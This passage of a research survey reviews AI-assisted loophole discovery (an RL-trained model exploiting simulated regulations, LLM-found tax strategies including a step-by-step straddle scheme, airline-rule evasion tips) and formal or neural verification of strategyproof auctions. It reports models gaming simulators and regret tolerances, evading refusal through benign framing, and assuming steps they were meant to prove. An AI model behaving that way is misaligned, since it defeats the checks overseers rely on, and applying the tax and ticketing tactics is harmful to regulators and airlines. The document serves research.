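Here q is the plan's rank within its group, from 0 to 1. Suppose the best earlier score is 100, five valid plans score 150, 120, 90, 60 and 40, and a sixth is invalid because it breaks a patch. With evenly spaced ranks, the rewards are 2, 1.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Their average is 1, so training reinforces the first two plans, neither reinforces nor discourages the third, and discourages the rest. Each environment had a budget of 60 plans over ten rounds.

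### A plan for cheap flights

In one historical environment, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on a flight and 50 points for arriving. A well-known trick is hidden-city ticketing. If a direct flight to Chicago costs $300 and a ticket to a more distant city via Chicago costs $180, the traveller can buy the second ticket, leave the airport in Chicago and score 120 + 50 = 170 points.

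The trained policy wrote a plan that used this trick and several others. Under the plan, the traveller carries only hand luggage, because checked bags go to the final destination, and keeps frequent-flyer numbers off unusual bookings. The traveller also books seven to sixteen weeks ahead and compares fuel surcharges. Liu and colleagues report that the plan matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key.

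Some of these matches are generous. Liu and colleagues interpret the advice on surcharges as an attack on a gap in auditing, but comparing total prices is what any careful shopper does. The advice on frequent-flyer numbers helps the traveller escape penalties for breaking the airline's terms, which is closer to evasion than to using a loophole. A single answer can also match many amendments by listing many tactics, as this plan does.

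### What training added

Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other ways of using the 60 attempts that left the model's weights unchanged. Recall is the share of items in the answer key that at least one discovered strategy matched. Precision is the share of discovered strategies that matched an item in the answer key.

| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
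|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Sampling in a single pass | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

On the historical rules, training improved recall by 7.5 percentage points over sampling the original model. If every environment has ten amendments, as the airline one does, training raised the count from 172 to 196 out of 320 amendments. Most of the ability was therefore present before training.

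Some of reinforcement learning's advantage over repeated prompting also appeared very early. The first strategy it found matched 44% of the answer key on average, compared with 32% for repeated prompting. Training had had little opportunity to change the policy by then, so chance or differences in procedure may explain part of the gap.

Evolutionary search beat training on both sets of planted loopholes, slightly on the synthetic rules and by a wide margin on the fictional ones, where single-pass sampling was also well ahead of training. Liu and colleagues argue that each of these environments is built around one planted weakness, so further adaptation gains little once a method has found it, whereas real regulations have several weaknesses to discover in turn. They also found that a policy trained only on the historical rules could beat one trained directly on the planted sets by more than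 15 points. That comparison uses the best checkpoint from the historical training, which somewhat favours the historically trained policy.

Four other open models trained in the same way reached between 46% and 52% recall on the historical rules, so the behaviour is not limited to one model. Without those four models' scores before training, however, we cannot tell how much training contributed.

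### Memory, novelty and the simulator

The historical loopholes come from news reports, online forums and policy documents that may have been in the language model's original training data. Some, such as hidden-city ticketing, are well known. The fictional environments are the main test of whether the policy could do more than repeat past cases, because no published article describes a loophole in their invented institutions. Its recall of 52% there shows that it could, although it may still have recognised familiar types of loophole, since the planted ones came from published categories.

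The drug-patent environment has the same difficulty. Under US law, a brand-name drug company could once obtain successive 30-month delays to a generic competitor's approval. The first patch produced during training closed this loophole, as Congress did in 2003. Later patches limited payments to competitors for staying off the market. The Supreme Court opened such payments to antitrust challenge in 2013. Even later patches resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. Liu and colleagues describe this match between the order of the patches and the order of the real reforms only as a tendency. A model familiar with the long public debate about drug patents could produce all three reforms from memory.

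The study's measure of novelty is weak evidence of discovery. It counts a strategy as novel if it matches nothing in the answer key and is not a near-duplicate of another strategy. By this measure, 12.8% of the trained policy's historical strategies were novel, compared with 34.2% of the synthetic and 32.6% of the fictional ones. But an unmatched strategy also lowers precision, so the same answer can count as both a mistake and a discovery. Feasibility ratings, on a scale of 1 to 4, averaged 2.8 for the historical strategies and 1.9 for the fictional ones. Some of the "novel" strategies may not work, and Liu and colleagues agree that they need separate checking.

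Gemini-3-flash simulated the results, wrote the patches, matched strategies to the answer key and rated their quality, so one model's errors could affect every stage. Liu and colleagues therefore compared its matches with human judgements on 100 pairs of strategies and amendments. The model agreed with the final human label on 93 pairs, while the two initial annotators agreed with each other on 83. In one typical error, the model counted a plan to remove pre-ticked consent boxes as a match, even though the amendment required their removal.

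They also checked whether the policy had learned to exploit the simulator instead of the rules. When the policy model was shown two plans for the same prompt, it picked the higher-scoring one 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. This is only partly reassuring, because reinforcement learning can favour wording that the simulator happens to reward even if the model cannot predict the score when asked. None of the checks tested whether a plan would hold up before a real regulator or court.

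### Penalties, defences and patches

Raising the penalties in the scoring rules did little to prevent exploits. Liu and colleagues multiplied every penalty by factors from 0 to 20 and left the rewards unchanged. Higher penalties delayed the first successful exploit, but recall stayed about the same. One likely reason is that plans that comply with the rules seldom trigger penalties, so the size of the penalties has little effect on them.

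Changes to the training process also had limited effects. In three environments covering insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy, recall averaged 0.70 with no defence. The most effective defence made the policy's outputs less random, which lowered recall to 0.57. Keeping the policy close to the original model, rewarding varied output and periodically resetting the trained weights left recall between 0.63 and 0.73. With so few environments, small differences mean little. If each has ten amendments, the drop from 0.70 to 0.57 is four amendments out of thirty.

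The models often refused when bluntly asked to hack a system, but hardly ever when asked to score well. This supports Schneier's concern about accidental exploits, though for a different reason than Schneier's. The models evidently associated the blunt request with wrongdoing, but the ordinary request did not trigger that association. Asking the policy to review its own strategies helped only a little, since it flagged 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It caught loopholes with obvious legal or ethical problems more reliably than those that relied on vague procedures or interactions between institutions.

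Liu and colleagues then extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five historical environments, adding patches throughout.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Round with the best score | Amendments matched | Plans passing in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 50 | 80% | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 70% | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 36 | 30% | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 70% | 0% |
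| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 80% | 0% |

The model kept finding loopholes, but they became less profitable. In the airline environment, it never improved on its score from round 0, before any training. Many patches banned a visible feature of an exploit but left the underlying mechanism intact, so later plans used the same mechanism in language that sounded more compliant. Liu and colleagues conclude that exploits and patches keep evolving in response to each other without stabilizing.

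The last column complicates that conclusion, because no plan passed in the final round in four of the five environments. The patches may have closed every loophole the policy could still find, or they may have become so broad that honest plans broke them too. These figures do not show which happened. The airline row also shows how much the matching can vary, since its 65 loopholes together matched seven of the ten amendments, while the single plan described earlier matched nine.

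### Finding real tax strategies

Blair-Stanek and colleagues worked with actual US tax law instead of a simulation. They collected 36 known tax-minimisation strategies, 29 of them from a public list kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Each strategy took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct, because the public sources omit details a taxpayer would need. For each one, the researchers recorded the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's situation, the goals and the steps.

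In one test, a model had to supply a missing step in a known tax strategy. The best results matched the original step in slightly more than half of the cases. In another test, the model received the laws, facts and goals but none of the steps. A tax expert judged that 11 of 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models, would work. Blair-Stanek and colleagues argue that a model that had memorised the known strategies would have scored higher.

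One of o1-preview's successful strategies appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which passes its gains and losses to its participants, and a straddle, a pair of investments in which one side gains what the other loses. Suppose the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and one side of the straddle gains $100 while the other loses $100.

1. The fund sells the losing side, and the taxpayer receives $90 of the loss.
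2. The other participants add money until the taxpayer's share falls to 10%.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning side, and the taxpayer receives $10 of the gain.

The fund has made no money overall, but the taxpayer can report a net loss of $80. Selling both sides in one year avoids Congress's restrictions on straddles. The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier version of the strategy. Their expert judged it workable, but no court has ruled on it.

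Checking such strategies is harder for the models than generating them. The researchers replaced one step in each of the 36 known strategies so that the strategy would clearly fail. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still judged between 12 and 20 of the altered strategies viable. These models' grades for complete strategies correlated only weakly to moderately with the expert's (0.30 to 0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A tax lawyer may therefore spend hours ruling out each unworkable strategy.

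### Translating the law into code

Checking would take much less work with a formal version of the law. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) translates about a dozen legal sources into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, then uses a planner to search for ways to organise a multinational company that owns a patent.

The program records where each company is based and managed, which company owns it, and who owns or licenses the patent. The planner can create a subsidiary, license the patent or transfer it. Each action is listed with the law that permits it, and each company claims the largest tax reduction that the encoded rules allow. The search picks structures to extend at random, favouring simple ones at first and gradually giving more weight to those with high after-tax profits.

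To isolate the effect of the law, the researchers compared only structures that earn revenue in all four modelled countries (the US, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland). Each of these structures has total revenue of $1.13 billion, so ideally they would leave about the same profit after tax. Instead, they fell into groups with distinct levels of profit. In the most profitable group, companies used a Dutch tax provision about 2.9 times per structure, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups.

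A second program then learned rules that describe the most profitable structures. In the central pattern, known as the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the other companies. The researchers already knew this scheme when they chose which laws and actions to encode, so the result shows that the method can recover a known loophole, but not that it would find an unknown one.

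Fratrič and colleagues also prove that if removing a certain set of tax-avoidance plans would improve social welfare, and some rule bans exactly those plans, then adopting the rule improves welfare. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the hard part is finding such a rule. In the experiment, the learned rules had a precision of 83%. Fratrič and colleagues warn that any such rule comes from a limited sample of plans under one interpretation of the law, and they recommend banning only the most serious cases.

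If the rules were formally encoded, a program could check every structure with up to, say, six companies. If it found none that reduced the tax below a chosen level, that would prove that the encoded rules allow no such structure of that size. The planner only sampled the possible structures, so it provides no such proof. Even a complete check would miss schemes that depend on something left out of the encoding, such as a treaty or the use of a loan instead of a patent licence.

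The translation can also be wrong. Fratrič and colleagues found that even the larger language models they tried were not reliable enough at turning legal conditions into Prolog, and they call this the main bottleneck. Newer models may do better, but someone still has to check that the code matches the law. Blair-Stanek and colleagues doubt that the approach can scale, given the effort needed to translate just a few sections of tax law.

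Ambiguous provisions need more than one translation into code. The Prolog system allows this because users can add alternative versions of a rule. A program could then check that a loophole is absent under every version. The result would hold if a court chose any of those versions, but not if it adopted a reading that nobody had encoded.

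## Computer-checked proofs that a mechanism is strategyproof

Auction and matching rules are precise enough to write as mathematics, without the disputes over interpretation that arise with tax law, so a computer can check a proof that no participant ever gains by lying. Unlike checking cases one by one, such a proof can cover any number of bidders and infinitely many possible bids.

### What a proof assistant checks

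A proof assistant is a program in which a user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. It accepts the theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Isabelle, Coq and Lean are widely used examples. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), which analyses a trading card game in Lean, explains that a small program called the kernel re-checks every proof.

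Because of this final check, the source of a proof doesn't matter. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models for this reason: if a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. A person who relies on the theorem still has to trust three things:

- **The kernel.** A bug there could let a false proof through, though the kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely.
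- **The definitions.** A theorem about second-price auctions is about whatever the file defines a second-price auction to be.
- **The match with the real mechanism.** The software that runs an auction may differ from the auction in the theorem.

Lean also lets users leave gaps in a proof or add their own axioms, so a reader should check that the file contains neither. *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026), whose 3,700 lines of Lean came from long sessions with Claude Opus 4.7, recommends a tool called the comparator. The comparator replays a proof through the kernel in a sandbox, so a referee doesn't have to read the proof.

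No proof assistant fully guarantees that running software matches the theorem proved about it. In *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (2026), Lean checks a version of the matching procedure that uses exact real numbers and can't run on a computer. Separate Python code runs the procedure. Kerber and colleagues describe a way to reduce this risk, used in a 2015 project that specified an auction twice in Isabelle, once in the usual mathematical style and once as a step-by-step calculation, and proved the two equivalent. Isabelle then generated the auction software from the step-by-step version.

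### The second-price theorem in Isabelle

Kerber and colleagues used Isabelle to check the theorem that honest bidding is always best in a second-price auction. In plain notation, their formal statement is:

```
assume   N is a set of more than one bidder
         v gives each bidder in N a value of zero or more
         A is a second-price auction
         b = v   (every bidder bids their value)
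show     b is an equilibrium in weakly dominant strategies
```

A separate definition explains the last line. Take any bidder i and any list of bids w. Let w′ be the same list with i's bid replaced by i's true value. If A can produce an outcome (x, p) from w and an outcome (x′, p′) from w′, where x records who wins and p who pays what, then

```
payoff(v_i, x′_i, p′_i) ≥ payoff(v_i, x_i, p_i)
```

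This is the strategyproofness condition, where w is the lie and w′ is the truth. It must hold for every outcome A allows, including those in ties, where the rules may permit more than one winner.

The formal version requires more than one bidder, since a lone bidder faces no second-highest bid. The textbook statement omits this condition. The proof has four cases, since the honest bid may win or lose and so may the alternative. A textbook proof can assume that a losing bidder did not bid more than everyone else, but the Isabelle proof must derive this by contradiction from the definition of the auction. The main file has 185 lines, and all six files together have 404. After compression, the formal proof was 1.1 times as long as the paper version. The typical ratio is about four, and this one was lower partly because the paper version was unusually detailed.

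A correct proof can still establish the wrong thing. The inequality covers every outcome that A allows, so it holds trivially if A allows none. If someone defined the auction so strictly that no outcome satisfied the definition, Isabelle would accept the theorem even though it would not apply to any real auction. The 2015 project ruled this out by proving that its auction produces exactly one outcome for every set of bids.

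For a simple auction, a program may be able to do part of the proof. In 2009, Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos checked the second-price auction with a model checker, a program that explores every state of a finite system. They replaced each bid with a label saying whether it was above, equal to or below the bidder's value, and proved by hand that this loses nothing relevant. The model checker then took a quarter of a second to verify that the auction is strategyproof for any number of bidders.

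### Comparing an honest run with a lying run

More complex mechanisms need more help from automation. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, write the mechanism and one participant's utility as a program, then compare two runs of it. The participant is honest in run 1 and may report anything in run 2. Truthfulness becomes three statements about the pair of runs:

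```
value_1   = value_2      the true value is the same in both runs
bid_1     = value_1      the bid in run 1 is honest
utility_1 ≥ utility_2    run 1 is at least as good
```

The bid in run 2 can be anything, so a proof covers every possible lie. The programmer annotates parts of the program with facts of this kind, and a tool called HOARe² works out the logical formulas that must be true for the annotations to hold. It passes these formulas to automatic solvers, which either prove them or stop without a proof.

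With suitable annotations, the tool verified the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism without further human help. VCG chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the others' loss, the rule that removed the incentive for demand reduction in the earlier two-unit auction. If everyone else's reports are fixed and the outcome is o, participant j's utility is

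```
(j's true value for o) + (the others' reported value for o)
    − (the highest total the others could reach without j)
```

The last term does not depend on j's report. The first two terms add up to the total value of the outcome, counting j's true value. If j reports honestly, the mechanism maximises this sum, so j cannot do better by lying.

### A reduction that makes honesty best on average

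The main test for Barthe and colleagues was a method, published by Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian in 2011, that turns any algorithm for choosing outcomes into a mechanism where honesty is best on average. In symbols, this property (Bayesian incentive compatibility) is:

```
average of u_i(f(true_i, others)) ≥ average of u_i(f(lie_i, others))
```

A participant's type is their private information, such as how much they value an item. The average is taken over the other participants' true types, which are drawn from a known distribution, and over any random choices the mechanism makes. The inequality must hold for every participant, every true type and every lie, but it need not hold for every combination of reports by the others.

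Suppose a badly designed algorithm schedules computer jobs based on whether users report them as urgent or relaxed. An urgent user gets an average value of 4 by reporting "urgent" and 6 by reporting "relaxed", so would lie. A relaxed user gets 1 by reporting "urgent" and 2 by reporting "relaxed", so would tell the truth.

The method puts a small market between the users and the algorithm. For each user, it proceeds as follows:

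1. It draws some random types from the known distribution and places the user's report at a random position among them. These are the buyers.
2. It draws an equal number of random types to serve as the goods. Each of these is a report that could go to the algorithm.
3. It sets a buyer's value for each good to the average value that someone of the buyer's type would get if the algorithm received that report.
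4. It uses VCG to match buyers to goods. The algorithm receives the report matched to the user, and the user pays the VCG price.

Suppose an urgent user and a relaxed buyer are competing for two goods, an "urgent" report and a "relaxed" report. The user values the "relaxed" report at 6 and the "urgent" one at 4, while the other buyer values them at 2 and 1. If the user is honest, VCG gives them the "relaxed" report, because that makes the total value 6 + 1 = 7 rather than 4 + 2 = 6. It charges them 1, the amount the other buyer loses by getting the "urgent" report instead, so the user gains 5. If the user claims to be relaxed, the two buyers look identical, and the user gets either the "relaxed" report at a price of 1, for a gain of 5, or the "urgent" report at no charge, for a gain of 4. The lie never helps, because the market already makes any worthwhile substitution.

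The one delicate step in the argument is showing that the substitution leaves the distribution of types unchanged. This matters because the values in step 3 assume that the algorithm's other inputs follow the distribution of true types, and those inputs are themselves substitutes from other users' markets. The distribution stays the same because the goods are random draws from it, each good goes to exactly one buyer, and the user's position among the buyers is random.

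The automatic solvers proved all but three of the required formulas. Barthe and colleagues proved two of these, both minor, by hand in Coq. They proved the third, the claim about the distribution, in EasyCrypt, a tool built for cryptographic proofs, by rewriting the program in small steps that preserve its behaviour. The main step moved the random choice of the user's position from before the matching to after it, and the last version of the program simply drew one type from the distribution.

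The proof leaves the algorithm unspecified, so it covers every mechanism built this way. It assumes that the mechanism is given the true distribution and can calculate the averages exactly, and that everyone else reports honestly. It also takes some facts about basic operations, such as averaging, as axioms.

### Mechanisms that participants can check themselves

A strategyproof mechanism works as intended only if participants believe that honesty is safe. Barthe and colleagues cite a study of graduate admissions in psychology in Israel, where nearly 20% of applicants obviously misrepresented their preferences under a strategyproof mechanism. They suggest that the designer publish a formal proof of strategyproofness, which participants' computers can check. This would help only people who trust the checker. When officials in Denver and New Orleans told parents to list schools in their true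 order, few of the parents interviewed trusted the advice.

In *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, Brânzei and Procaccia (2014) propose that participants check the mechanism itself, without being given a proof. For arbitrary mechanisms this is extremely hard and can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm is right in every case. Suppose a participant who reports the whole number k wins $1 if some unrelated program finishes within k steps. Someone whose true number is 0 gains by reporting a large number if the program ever finishes, but nobody can gain by lying if it never does. Deciding whether this mechanism is strategyproof therefore means deciding whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for all programs. A designer can still write a proof for one particular mechanism, because the proof doesn't have to work for any other.

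Brânzei and Procaccia avoid the problem by restricting the form of the mechanism. Their example places a facility, such as a library, on a street. Each participant reports a location and wants the library as close as possible. The mechanism must be a decision tree that compares two reports at each branch and ends in leaves, each of which places the library at a fixed weighted average of the reports. This tree finds the median of three reports:

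```
x1 ≥ x2?
   yes:  x2 ≥ x3?   yes → x2
                    no  → x1 ≥ x3?   yes → x3,  no → x1
   no:   the same, with x1 and x2 exchanged
```

To check a tree, the algorithm goes through each participant and each pair of leaves. It tests whether some set of true locations leads to one leaf while a lie by that participant leads to the other leaf and a closer library. All the conditions are linear inequalities, so the algorithm can use standard linear programming for the test. The median tree has six leaves and needs at most 432 small linear programs.

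Any solution to one of these programs is a counterexample. For a single-leaf tree that takes the average, one counterexample is the voter in the earlier tax-rate example who reports 0% instead of 20%.

The checking time grows only polynomially with the number of participants and the size of the tree, but the check has to cover every leaf. For example, suppose a large tree always uses participant 1's location. Changing one leaf to use the average makes the tree manipulable, and a checker that skipped that leaf could not distinguish the new tree from the original.

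Participants can therefore check only small trees, and small trees may place the library badly. The median minimises the total distance, but a tree that finds it for 101 participants needs at least 50 comparisons on every path, so it has more than 10^15 leaves. A tree small enough to check must have a short path, on which it compares only a few participants' reports. The table shows the worst-case distance as a multiple of the best possible, for n participants.

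| Strategyproof mechanism | Total distance | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Any size or form | 1 | 2 |
| Small tree without chance | proportional to n / log n | 2 |
| Small tree with chance | 1 + ε, for any fixed ε > 0 | 2 |

Randomization removes nearly all of the loss in total distance. Even using the location of a randomly chosen participant keeps the expected total below twice the minimum. The trees in the last row are strategyproof however the random draw turns out. If lying only has to be unhelpful on average over the draw, a factor of 1.5 is possible for the longest distance, but Brânzei and Procaccia do not know how to check that weaker property efficiently. They studied only this problem and left open whether a similar restriction would work for auctions of several items. Solvers can do comparable checks for some auctions computed by neural networks and some games in blockchain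 protocols.

### Formalising published economics with AI

Writing formal proofs used to require a specialist and a lot of time. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of economics papers that a language-model agent translated into Lean. Garg wrote none of the Lean code. By July 2026, the library covered 20 papers fully and four partly, in 986,391 lines. These papers include Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper on deferred acceptance, Roth's 1982 paper on incentives in matching, and a truthfulness proof for combinatorial auctions, where bidders can bid on bundles of items.

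The agent lists a paper's definitions and theorems, translates them into Lean, and writes and revises proofs until Lean accepts them. It puts the translated statements in a short separate file, because only they need to be compared with the paper. A language model that has not seen the paper translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, and another judges whether the result matches the original.

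Garg prints reports for three of the papers. The judge found mismatches in 3 of 27 statements in a paper on seller ratings, 12 of 48 in one on fair division, and 8 of 39 in the one on combinatorial auctions, for a total of 23 of 114. The reports attribute all 23 to documented gaps or added conditions, such as results from complexity theory that the library doesn't yet contain. Two of the three papers are among the four that are only partly complete, so the total is not an estimate of the error rate across the library.

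The 91 matches are also weaker evidence than they seem because the translator and the judge are the same kind of agent and may make the same mistakes, as Garg acknowledges. Across all 24 papers, the library lists 865 statements for human review, and people had reviewed ten of them. They marked two as uncertain because these depend on the library's own definitions of terms such as convexity. Garg could not tell whether the Lean definition of one standard algorithm was right.

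The project found no fatal errors in published papers, only smaller ones. One bound was missing a factor of 2, which did not affect the main result. A theorem in the ratings paper, that a quantity strictly decreases, is false when a product's quality is exactly 0 or 1. Some true theorems had incorrect proofs, and the agent found new proofs for them.

Earlier work found similar problems. Kerber and colleagues report that Tobias Nipkow could not formalise one of three published proofs of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a central result about voting, because a key step was incomplete. The original author filled the gaps in a later version. A computer search by Geist and Endriss showed that no ranking can satisfy all four axioms from a 2000 paper on ranking sets of options.

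### Cheaper proofs and the wrong theorem

The tokens used for Garg's first 13 papers and about five more in progress were worth roughly $16,000 at list prices, or about $900 per paper. Larger formal proofs are also starting to need less human labour. In 2014, a team completed a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres after about 20 person-years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, in 13 million lines of Lean.

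Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026). Some of them show that a test program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That property means much the same for every program, whereas a theorem about incentives needs a model of what participants value and which moves they can make.

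Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift from writing proofs to stating the right property. Garg already finds that most errors arise in translating statements. The agent sometimes assumed an intermediate step it was supposed to prove, and Lean accepted the result because the theorem was true under that assumption. In *EconCSLib* (2026), a separate project by Bei, Ma and colleagues, a human expert writes the main definitions and statements, and a language model helps with the proofs. This makes the library more trustworthy but slower to build.

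Authors can also state exactly what the computer checked. *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) studies how to divide a resource so that nobody much prefers another's share. It lists the theorems that its Lean proof covers and notes that its running-time claims in the broader model rest on the written proofs alone.

Another safeguard is to test a formal definition on cases with known answers. The second-price auction should satisfy a definition of strategyproofness, and the first-price auction should not. If both satisfy it, the definition is wrong, and so is any guarantee that relies on it.

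## Learned auctions and allocation rules: measured regret and exact verification

A proof assistant can check an existing auction design, but for many auctions nobody knows the best design. In 1981 the economist Roger Myerson worked out which strategyproof auction of a single item earns the seller the most on average, provided the bidders' values are independent. Auctions of several items are much harder. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, still describe optimal design as analytically intractable outside structured settings. Researchers therefore train neural networks to run such auctions.

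A second item makes the auction harder to design because the seller can bundle the two. Suppose one buyer values each item at a random amount between 0 and 1. Selling them separately at 0.5 each earns an average of 0.5 in total. Selling them only as a pair, at about 0.82, earns 0.544. The best strategyproof auction offers the single items as well as the pair and earns about 0.55.

Linear programming can find the best auction if bids are rounded to a few levels, but the problem soon becomes too large. Dütting and colleagues tried it with two bidders, three items and five possible values per item. Each bidder then has 5³ = 125 possible sets of values, which makes 15,625 combinations. Each bidder has 124 possible lies in each combination, so the program must satisfy nearly four million inequalities. Solving it took 69 hours, and the rounding left a regret of 0.019. A neural network took nine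 hours and had a measured regret below 0.001. With ten levels per item, the linear program would have about two billion inequalities.

### RegretNet

That network was RegretNet, which has two parts that take the same bids as input. One outputs the probability that each bidder receives each item. The other outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, and the bidder's payment is that fraction of the reported value of their expected allocation. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than the expected allocation is worth to them.

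Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

```
− revenue  +  Σ λ_i · regret_i  +  (ρ/2) · (Σ regret_i)²
```

The first term favours revenue and the other two penalise regret. Each bidder i has a separate weight λ_i. After every 100 updates, the program raises λ_i by ρ times that bidder's current regret, so the penalty keeps growing while the bidder can still gain by lying.

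Calculating regret requires finding the misreport that benefits a bidder most, so every training step includes a small search for exploits. For each sampled set of values and each bidder, the program starts with a misreport and takes 25 gradient steps to improve it. It then changes the network so that the bidder gains less from the resulting misreport.

Dütting and colleagues trained auctions with up to five bidders and ten items in under 13 hours each. Where theorists already knew the best auction, RegretNet came close to it. For the buyer with two items, it earned 0.554, slightly more than the 0.550 from the best strategyproof auction. Dütting and colleagues attribute the excess to the small regret that remained. The revenue figure also assumes that everyone bids honestly, even though bidders could gain slightly by lying.

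### Why measured regret is only a lower bound

Measured regret can be lower than true regret because the search may not try the best lie, as Kong and colleagues note. Gradient search can miss even a large gain. In the earlier two-unit auction, it would do so if it started from the honest bid, where small changes bring no improvement. Starting from many random bids helps. Dütting and colleagues used 1,000 starting points and 2,000 steps from each in their final tests, but even this can't guarantee that the search finds the best lie. Search settings can greatly change the estimate, as with the neural auction whose estimated regret rose 28-fold under a different search.

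Dütting and colleagues also prove that, with enough training samples, average regret on the samples is close to average regret over the whole distribution. The theorem assumes regret is computed from the best possible lie in each sample, so it limits the error from using too few samples but not the error from failing to find that lie.

### A rule that passed its tests

Language models can write allocation rules as ordinary, readable code. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, Thach, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write Python rules for placing facilities on a street that runs from 0 to 1. Each agent reports a location and wants a facility as close as possible. Over 20 generations, an evolutionary search kept 16 rules at a time and had the model modify them or write new ones. A rule's score was the weighted average distance to the nearest facility,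 plus a penalty of 1 if its measured regret exceeded a small tolerance. The regret test used 1,000 sets of locations and ten misreports per agent.

One of the best rules places two facilities for five agents, one with weight 5 and the others with weight 1. It sorts the agents by location, splits them into a lower and an upper group, and places a facility at each group's weighted median, the first location at which the running total of weights reaches half the group's total. The tests found no regret.

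The same method fails for six agents with weights 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 and true locations 0, 1/13, 10/13, 11/13, 12/13 and 1. The third agent gains by reporting a location between the fourth and fifth agents, such as 11.5/13.

| | Agent 3 reports 10/13 (the truth) | Agent 3 reports 11.5/13 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower group | 0, 1/13, 10/13 | 0, 1/13, 11/13 |
| Weights | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 1 |
| Upper group | 11/13, 12/13, 1 | 11.5/13, 12/13, 1 |
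| Weights | 1, 1, 1 | 5, 1, 1 |
| Facilities | 1/13 and 12/13 | 1/13 and 11.5/13 |
| Agent 3's true distance | 2/13 | 1.5/13 |

The lie moves agent 3 into the upper group, where its weight of 5 exceeds the other two weights combined, so the facility goes wherever agent 3 reports. A report just above 11/13 would cut its distance to just over 1/13. This manipulation is hard to call a loophole because it reduces the weighted total distance from 17/13 to 15/13, as the planner wanted, although agents 5 and 6 end up further from a facility.

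The rule is strategyproof in the setting the tests covered, with five agents and a single heavy one. If the heavy agent is furthest to the left, for example, the facilities always go to the first and fourth locations, and no agent can bring either facility closer by lying. Thach and colleagues found the failure by reading the code and thinking about other weights for the agents, which nobody could do with a neural network's parameters.

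Rules written for five equally weighted agents and four facilities had a measured regret of 0.0007 in that setting and 0.0044 to 0.0064 when run with ten agents.

The score's tolerance for small regret was also a weakness. In four of the twelve five-agent settings with more than one facility, the winning rule's average distance matched, to five decimal places, that of the best rule that ignores incentives. All four rules had nonzero measured regret. The evolutionary search seems to have found manipulable rules whose regret was small enough to avoid the penalty.

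### Computing the best lie exactly

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, replaced the gradient search with a method that finds the best lie and proves that no better one exists. The method relies on the fact that networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network's outputs are linear functions of the bids.

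Mixed-integer programming can handle functions like this. It maximises a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Let x be a unit's weighted sum, which always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, and let y be its output. A variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, records the unit's state:

```
y ≥ 0        y ≤ U · δ
y ≥ x        y ≤ x − L · (1 − δ)
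```

These constraints force y to be 0 when δ is 0 and to equal x when δ is 1. With one such set of constraints for each unit, the program describes the network exactly, and a solver can maximise the bidder's utility over all possible bids. The solver divides the problem into branches by fixing some of the δs, and discards any branch that cannot contain a better lie than the best one found so far. When no branches remain, the best lie found is the best possible. A unit whose sum never changes sign needs no δ, so Curry and colleagues trained their networks to have many such units.

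They also had to change RegretNet. Its allocation step uses exponentials, which are not piecewise linear, so they substituted a function that is. The payment was a bigger problem because it multiplies two outputs that both depend on the bids. They could either keep the product and solve a harder program, or let the network output payments directly and penalise overcharging during training, which removes the guarantee that honest bidders never lose money. About 5% of cases then violated that guarantee, by 0.0002 or less on average. Training also became unstable, so they trained the new network to imitate an ordinary RegretNet.

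The table gives results for the version without the payment guarantee. Values for each item range from 0 to 1.

| Bidders × items | Average solving time | Average certified regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 2 | 0.03 seconds | 0.011 |
| 2 × 2 (first bidder) | 5.5 seconds | 0.011 |
| 3 × 2 | 5.0 seconds | 0.021 |
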